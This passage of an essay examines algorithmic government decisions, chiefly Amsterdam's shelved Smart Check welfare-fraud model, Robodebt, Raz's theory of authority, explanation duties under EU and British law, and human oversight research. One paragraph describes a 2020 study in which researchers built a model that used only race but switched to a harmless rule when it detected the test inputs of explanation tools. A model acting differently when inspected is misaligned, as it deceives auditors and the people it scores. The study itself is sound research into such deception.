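After the childcare scandal, the city of Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved an investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a problem in more of the cases it investigated. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, describes how the model worked and what went wrong. The city gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on data that it could not legally share.

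The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was gender or nationality. The developers chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect. They trained the model on past investigations, so it could reproduce earlier investigators' prejudices. Nationality could still influence the score through facts that correlate with it.

The city first tried the model on earlier applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

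| Result of the first model | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The model was harsher on foreigners by the first three measures but harsher on Dutch citizens by the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. These figures imply that investigators considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating but only 47% of the Dutch ones. When two groups differ in this way, no adjustment can make an imperfect model equal by all four measures. The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear the same share of needless investigations.

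To do this, the developers changed how much weight each past case carried in training. The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared in tests, though the gap between parents and other applicants grew. In summer 2023 the city used the new version on real applications for about three months. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding real problems.

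The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, and dropped the whole project in autumn 2024 after spending about five years and hundreds of thousands of euros on it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that political pressure had been growing and that a council of welfare recipients consulted by the city had sharply criticised the plan.

Amsterdam's model failed at everything it was supposed to do, but the city's testing worked. It revealed the failure within months, and the city stopped. In the earlier Dutch case, it took a regulator's investigation to establish that the model discriminated. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

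The process still had weaknesses. Real applicants went through unnecessary investigations during the pilot, in which an investigator can ask for bank statements or visit a home. Members of the welfare council had objected before the pilot but could not stop it. The public record is also still misleading. In its Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, the city marks the model as out of use but still claims that it judges applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally.

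The city's tests had shown that caseworkers also wrongly investigated women more often than men, so stopping the model did not make welfare checks fair. Some of the model's problems looked fixable. More than half of the cases in its training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in practice, so the model was set to flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved this, but not the new bias. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that people can establish discrimination only after it has happened, and suggests putting more effort into preventing fraud.

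### Was machine learning to blame?

A ban on machine learning would not have prevented Robodebt, which harmed the most people, or the English formula. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, dividing a year's wages by 26. The English formula was more elaborate, but people wrote its rules and published them.

A simple, explainable method doesn't seem to offer much protection either. Anyone with old payslips could have shown why a Robodebt calculation was wrong, but the scheme still ran for more than four years. Automation mattered because it let the department repeat the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times without an official looking at each person's work history.

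Machine learning did cause some problems of its own. Dutch caseworkers could not tell parents why the model had selected them, so parents could not correct misunderstandings. In Amsterdam, even developers who could inspect their model did not foresee how its bias would change in the pilot. Systems like these need testing on real cases and continued checks once in use. A fixed formula like Robodebt's needed legal advice that reached ministers and a test on a casual worker's payslips.

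### Why one error lasted four days and others lasted years

| | Dutch benefits | Robodebt | English grades | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could people see the errors? | Hardly, even caseworkers | Yes, with old payslips | Yes, all on one day | Only through the city's tests |
| Who had to prove what? | Parents had to show that everything was correct | Recipients had to disprove the debt | Schools had to appeal on narrow grounds | Investigators had to find a problem |
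| Could people refuse? | Only by giving up the allowance | No, it covered past years | No, though they could sit an exam in autumn | Only by not applying |
| Who was affected? | Mainly poorer families | People on benefits, now or in the past | Students from all backgrounds | Welfare applicants |
| Time from early complaints to the end | About six years | About three years | Four days | Months after the pilot |

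Errors came to light fastest in England because all students received their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. Robodebt's errors were just as easy to demonstrate, but they arrived in separate letters to people who often assumed the mistake was their own. Dutch parents had even less information, since nobody could say what had triggered the check.

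The burden of proof also affected how many errors officials saw. When a Robodebt recipient did not answer the department's letter, perhaps because it had gone to an old address, the department recorded a debt. If the debt was wrong but nobody disputed it, it looked the same in the department's records as a correct one. In Amsterdam, one employee had to confirm that a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. These checks gave the city a count of wrong flags, which it could use as evidence against its own model.

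The ability to refuse explains little of the difference in timing, because hardly anyone had it. Many people who paid a Robodebt had left the benefits system years before and could not withdraw from a scheme that went back as far as 2010, so their payments showed acquiescence at most.

The political influence of the people affected probably mattered a lot. The English students had parents in every constituency, including many who voted for the governing party, and newspapers treated them as victims from the first day. In the Netherlands and Australia, politicians had promised to be tough on benefit fraud, and people the state has called cheats do not easily win sympathy. But the errors in the English results were also easy to see, and the deadline was urgent because universities were filling their places that week. Four cases are too few to show how quickly the government would have given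 in if the students had been poorer or their results had come out one at a time.

### Automated decisions that people accept

Every spring the Swedish tax agency sends people a tax return that its computers have filled in with figures from employers and banks. Most people with simple finances look it over and approve it on a phone. There is no protest movement against this, and Swedes tend to rate the agency among the authorities they trust most, though some may just be putting up with the system. Robodebt also used income figures from employers, but it wrongly applied yearly totals to a fortnightly benefit, whereas the Swedish agency uses them for a yearly tax.

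A Swedish taxpayer can also spot a mistake on a payslip and correct it before the bill arrives. Cabinet ministers get the same kind of return as shop assistants, so a serious fault would quickly annoy people with influence. Chesterman counts an algorithm's consistency as an advantage for routine decisions like these. Even the Dutch benefits office calculated most childcare allowances automatically. The scandal there was about how the office treated the people it suspected, not those calculations.

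Selecting suspects by computer remains much more controversial. In Denmark, the authorities have used an algorithm called Really Single to predict whether people who claim benefits for single adults secretly have a partner. GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists, reports that one of the algorithm's inputs is an "unusual" or "atypical" living pattern. Someone with an unusual household has no obvious way to disprove that label. A person under investigation for benefit fraud compared the experience to sitting at the end of a gun.

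The Dutch tax authority still uses algorithms to choose which tax returns to check, and their use remains disputed in 2026. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), an article by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, discusses reports that the regulator had found more than 50 of these algorithms, about half of the total, to be unlawful. The tax authority considers that an exaggeration, because the regulator's letter only questioned whether they complied with data protection law. Like the childcare parents before them, taxpayers whom these algorithms select cannot easily find out whether the selection was fair.

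## What would give an algorithm the right to decide about a person?

The usual argument for letting an algorithm decide is that it performs better. If a model finds more fraud than caseworkers do and flags fewer honest people, an official who ignores it will make more mistakes. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the most influential philosophical version of this argument, though he was writing about human authorities.

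### The argument from performance

Under Raz's test, the "normal justification thesis", one person has authority over another if the second person would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by working things out alone. For example, a ship's captain entering an unfamiliar harbour already has good reason to stay off the sandbanks, and a local pilot knows where they are. The captain is more likely to avoid them by following the pilot's orders than by relying on his own judgment.

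Raz adds that a directive replaces some of the subject's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Simple arithmetic supports this, although it sounds like blind obedience. Suppose the pilot is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and the captain about 70%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the pilot will be right on 27 of those. If the captain overrules the pilot every time they disagree, he will be right 70% of the time, just as he would be without a pilot. Overruling the pilot helps only if the captain can tell which seven questions he has right.

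In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) sets out two further conditions. The authority must base its directives on reasons that already apply to its subjects, and deciding the matter well must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Under the second condition, a computer that chose better husbands than people do would still have no authority over whom anyone marries.

Raz later wrote that subjects must also be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they could rely on it only by luck. Kirby finds some passages in Raz's work that suggest subjects must actually believe the authority is legitimate, and others that suggest they need not. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises the requirement that legitimacy be knowable.

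The test doesn't obviously exclude machines. Raz compared following an authority with relying on technical devices, because in both cases people use their own judgement to decide what to rely on. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that some AI systems may already qualify as authorities on what to believe, even if nobody can follow their reasoning, because they are reliable and better placed than most people to know.

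### Where the argument works

A robotaxi does well on Raz's test if the subject is its rider. She wants to get home without being hurt or hurting anyone. Judging by Waymo's injury record, she is more likely to do that by letting the car drive than by driving herself, even if she is twice as careful as the average driver. If the car had a steering wheel and she took over whenever she felt nervous, she would be like the captain who overrules the pilot.

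She can also check her reasons for trusting the car, because Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage. Tesla's robotaxis might be just as safe, but a rider has no good way to find out. On Raz's later view, that alone would count against relying on them.

A driverless car's authority covers only steering and braking on certain streets, and the rider still chooses the destination. Someone who loves driving on mountain roads may have a reason to drive them herself, though the danger to other people limits how much that reason can justify.

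Unlike the rider, the pedestrian gets no directive from the car, so Raz's test does not apply to her. Whether the company may expose her to the car is a question about risk, and a good answer for the rider does not settle it.

### Where it fails

The fraud model could also have authority over several people, including the caseworker. She has reason to pay honest claimants and to stop dishonest ones. If the model sorts claims better than she can, then on Raz's argument she has a reason to check flagged claims first. Amsterdam's model failed even this modest test because it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding real problems.

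The argument fails for the parent whose payment stops. She has reason to report her circumstances truthfully and to repay anything she owes, but a flag doesn't help her do either. She also knows whether she lied on the form, which is the central question, while the model can only estimate the answer.

She does have a reason, as a taxpayer and a claimant, to want a benefits scheme that fraud does not drain. Sending in documents when the office asks helps her act on that reason. This gives the office some authority, and it may use a model to choose whom to ask, as it might use a lottery. But this does not show that the office may treat the model's flag as a finding against her.

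The model is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that directives rest on reasons that apply to the subject. Moving house may be correlated with past fraud, which makes it a clue about where to look, but it is not a reason to withhold childcare money. A caseworker who investigates may find a real reason, such as a false invoice, that could justify an order to repay.

A deeper objection is that Raz's test justifies too much. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz's complaint that the test cannot deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. The essay defends Raz against the charge that his theory sets no limits on what an authority may do, but treats Hershovitz's complaint about procedure as stronger.

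Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) raise the same worry with a more ordinary example in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. They ask why Magistrate Smith is entitled to set somebody's bail and Joe is not. Joe might be the better judge of character, but Smith was appointed and he wasn't. In their view, the question of who may hold power comes before questions of fairness, accuracy and efficiency, which concern how it is used. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly warns against assuming that an AI system is authorised because it performs well.

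Stone and Mittelstadt accept that an institution may go on using powers it already holds legitimately, so not every new program needs a vote in parliament. A benefits office that has always checked suspicious claims, for example, does not need new permission to check them in a different order. The problem arises when automation gives power to someone new. American judges use a risk score called COMPAS when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. By designing it, the company Northpointe gained influence over decisions that used to belong to the state, although no voter or legislature had chosen the company for that role.

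Consent could in principle give an algorithm this right, but Stone and Mittelstadt find that automated decisions usually lack it, because people can neither understand nor avoid the systems. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. In Amsterdam, at least, an elected city government was answerable for choosing which kind of unfairness its model should minimise.

### Decisions that citizens cannot understand

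The Irish legal scholar John Danaher thinks that algorithms can undermine legitimacy even if a proper authority uses them and the results are good. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, he uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure how people make decisions. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.

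Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products lie side by side. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything unless the computer directs them. Danaher fears that government could end up the same way, with officials adopting each system for sensible reasons until nobody can understand how government as a whole works.

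On his view, because the state can coerce taxpayers, respecting them as equals requires letting them examine and criticise the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders. Knowing only that a program makes the selection is not enough, but they do not need to understand every calculation. Even this middle level of understanding is hard to reach, because of secrecy, because learned systems produce rules that their developers did not choose, and because each program runs on top of many others.

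Danaher concedes that algorithms can catch tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and that a carefully built one might be less biased than officials. He also thinks that legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, so opacity is a loss to weigh against gains. This makes his argument more plausible but less decisive. The benefits of an opaque model could outweigh the loss if it is used to schedule road repairs, but they would have to be very large if it is used to accuse people of fraud.

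The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that nobody needs to read a caseworker's mind, which answers the obvious reply that human officials are opaque too. As Lazar (2022) points out in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, an office can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used, who made the decision and whether it treated similar cases alike, without describing anyone's private thoughts. An office that uses a model can show the same things if it keeps the records and does not claim trade secrecy to withhold them.

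### Who is owed an explanation?

Lazar argues that those who govern through algorithms owe explanations first to the whole political community and then to the individual. Citizens authorise officials to use power within limits, and this authorisation means very little if citizens cannot tell whether officials are staying within those limits.

Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen, and keeps no record. The next day, a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The constable was chosen but cannot prove it, so the passer-by cannot tell the constable from a bossy stranger. He concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

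On this view, a government must be able to explain its decisions if someone asks, though it does not have to explain every decision to everyone. The explanation must be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether the government is using its power properly. The parent's neighbours can therefore demand to know how the fraud model works even if it never flags them.

The strongest objection comes from medicine, where most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that works worse for known reasons. Lazar replies that opacity is tolerable in medicine because trials can verify the results, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors share their patients' goals.

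These features also help explain why opacity matters less in a car than in a benefits office. Crashes can be counted, and a robotaxi company loses money and possibly its permit if it injures its riders. Its interests match those of pedestrians less closely, since they pay it nothing, but it still has strong reasons not to hit them. The Dutch benefits office had to earn back its budget for extra checks by cutting awards, so its interests conflicted with those of the parents it investigated.

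Lazar is too pessimistic about verification. He notes that if a judge detains a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody can find out what that defendant would have done if released. Fraud models are easier to test, because an office can investigate a random sample of claims, including ones the model did not flag, and compare its findings with the model's flags.

### The law in Europe and Britain

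European law already requires some of these explanations, along with a right to contest decisions and to involve a human being.

| Law | What it covers | What people can demand | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | A human to intervene, a chance to comment, a way to contest | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, rules for "high-risk" uses | AI used in areas such as benefits, credit and hiring | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | December 2027 |
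| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Information, a chance to comment, a human to intervene, a way to contest | February 2026 |

Article 22 of the GDPR bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" left a large loophole, because an organisation could argue that a human had decided even if a clerk approved whatever the computer produced.

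In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how it worked, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The ruling narrowed a gap in the law, because otherwise the duty to explain would have fallen only on the bank, which didn't have the agency's information.

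By the same reasoning, a fraud score could count as a decision if a benefits office routinely stops payment because of it. A score that only puts a claim at the top of a caseworker's pile probably would not count as one.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in a concise and intelligible form, which of her data had been used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

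The AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the systems as well as the decisions. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee and override them, and public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using one. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, but it is less clear whether they include a model that only selects claims for checking. The Act mostly leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval rules.

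Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. An organisation may now make most serious decisions by computer alone without qualifying for one of the three exceptions, as long as it provides the safeguards in the table. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Under British law, a decision also counts as fully automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, so an organisation should not be able to avoid the rules by having a clerk approve everything. Because British law now allows by default most of the decisions that European law bans by default, it depends even more on whether the safeguards work.

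### Does an explanation help people contest a decision?

Lazar lists several things an office can explain even when it uses a large learned model: the rule it was trying to apply, the data it trained the model on, whether a small change in the input would have reversed the result, and who made the important choices. The office can also give a counterfactual explanation by stating what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

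Suppose the office flags scores above 0.80 and the parent's claim scores 0.84. The office tells her the score would have been 0.71 if she had not changed her working hours in the month she moved house. If she never changed her hours, she can show that the record is wrong. If she did, she can explain about the divorce, if somebody is willing to listen. But the office's explanation doesn't help if her complaint is that the model treats foreigners more harshly, because she would need results for thousands of other claimants to prove it. This is a good argument for Lazar's view that the public is owed explanations as well.

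Explanations can also mislead. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer could fool two popular methods for explaining models. These methods feed a model many slightly altered versions of a case and measure how the output changes. The researchers built a model that used only race to predict reoffending but switched to a harmless rule when given these artificial cases. The explanations then often pointed to the factor used in the harmless rule.

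Even an honest developer can choose among explanations. A complicated model may have dozens of correct counterfactuals for one person, and Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that an organisation in a dispute can pick whichever explanation suits it. For example, an office would rather cite the parent's working hours than her postcode.

Researchers have mostly tested explanations on the people who use models, with discouraging results. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept a computer's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Researchers have much less evidence on whether explanations help the people being scored win a dispute. Robodebt showed that being able to prove a mistake is not always enough.

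### Few people appeal, and many of them win

Governments rarely publish separate figures for appeals against automated decisions, but American health insurance offers a rough guide. The research organisation KFF found that private Medicare plans, which cover older people, wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part. Some insurers use algorithms in these decisions, but the figures do not show which refusals involved one.

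People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the high success rate of appeals does not mean that four fifths of all refusals were wrong. But appeals corrected only about 306,000 refusals, and more than 2.8 million were never appealed. If a fifth of those would have been overturned on appeal, the system left almost twice as many mistakes uncorrected as it corrected. People who are ill, short of money or unsure of the rules are probably the least likely to appeal, and benefit systems often deal with such people.

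A successful appeal may also leave the faulty rule in place. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that income averaging could not prove a debt under the Robodebt scheme. The department accepted the rulings in those cases but kept sending debt notices to other recipients. It did not challenge the rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have been public. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from them.

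Going by Martin and Waldman's surveys, an office can gain approval by offering an appeal even if hardly anyone uses it. To give people a real chance to contest its decisions, the office would have to keep paying their benefits until the appeal is over, look for similar cases whenever somebody wins, and publish the results.

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Lawmakers rely heavily on human oversight of algorithms. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to overrule the computer, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make it easier to adopt faulty systems and shift blame to the caseworkers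 who are supposed to catch the faults.

Newer experiments partly support him. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 on 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A reviewer who sees one applicant at a time can hardly notice a pattern that appears only across hundreds.

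It is less clear that people defer to computers in particular. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants did not follow advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public were more inclined to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed no such tendency, but they took part soon after the childcare scandal, when they had good reason to be careful.

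The most encouraging evidence comes from real work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a computer's risk score before they decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. The staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, which gave them information that did not depend on the score.

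In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to do better than the human alone when the human outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the human. A reviewer who is usually less accurate than the model improves decisions only if she can recognise the cases where she is right.

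A caseworker who sees only the parent's form and the score has little to base a decision on. If she telephones the parent and hears about the divorce, she has information the model lacks. When she sees the score may also matter. In two experiments published in 2024, Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed people's judgments more when they saw it before making up their own minds.

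Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that a particular kind of oversight works before they rely on it, and letting the public review and reject the plan. An office could easily produce this evidence by mixing claims with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. If they catch only one in ten, the law should not treat their signature as a safeguard.

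### Why nobody can appeal against a car's braking

All three safeguards need time. A benefits office can suspend a decision for a month and repay the money with interest, but a robotaxi has perhaps half a second to brake or steer, and nobody can reverse an injury. Waiting for a human to approve the manoeuvre would usually be a bad decision.

The pedestrian also has less to add than the parent, who can use an appeal to supply facts that only she knows. The car's sensors have already recorded nearly everything that mattered about the pedestrian, and her reason for crossing would not have changed how hard the car should brake.

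People already accept this arrangement in other emergencies. A surgeon who finds unexpected bleeding does not stop to hear objections. Society requires surgeons to be trained and licensed beforehand, and investigates if the patient dies. Advance approval and later investigation play the same roles for driverless cars, and they replace some functions of an appeal. Compensation repairs part of the harm, and an investigation can find the fault and correct it in every car, whereas appeals against Robodebt failed to correct its fault for everyone affected. But neither gives the injured person a right to be heard before the harm occurs.

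They also work only if somebody outside the company carries them out. American robotaxi makers certify their own vehicles, so there is little independent approval in advance. Anyone in the United States can petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect, and the agency has to grant or deny the request. This comes fairly close to an appeal against the software as a whole. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for special inspectors who, like air accident investigators, would investigate incidents to prevent further harm, without assigning blame.

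Engineers make many of the important choices months before a car meets a pedestrian. They decide how fast it may go past a school, how much room it leaves a cyclist, and whether it pulls over after a collision. That leaves plenty of time to publish these settings and let residents challenge them before a regulator. Cruise's rule about pulling over after a crash was one of these choices, and an outsider who knew of it could have asked what would happen if someone was under the car.

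Robotaxi companies also make slower, non-emergency decisions about particular people, such as closing a rider's account after a complaint or refusing to pick up passengers in a certain district. A rider who loses the only transport she can use alone, as a blind rider might, has much the same claim to an explanation and an appeal as the parent whose childcare money has stopped.
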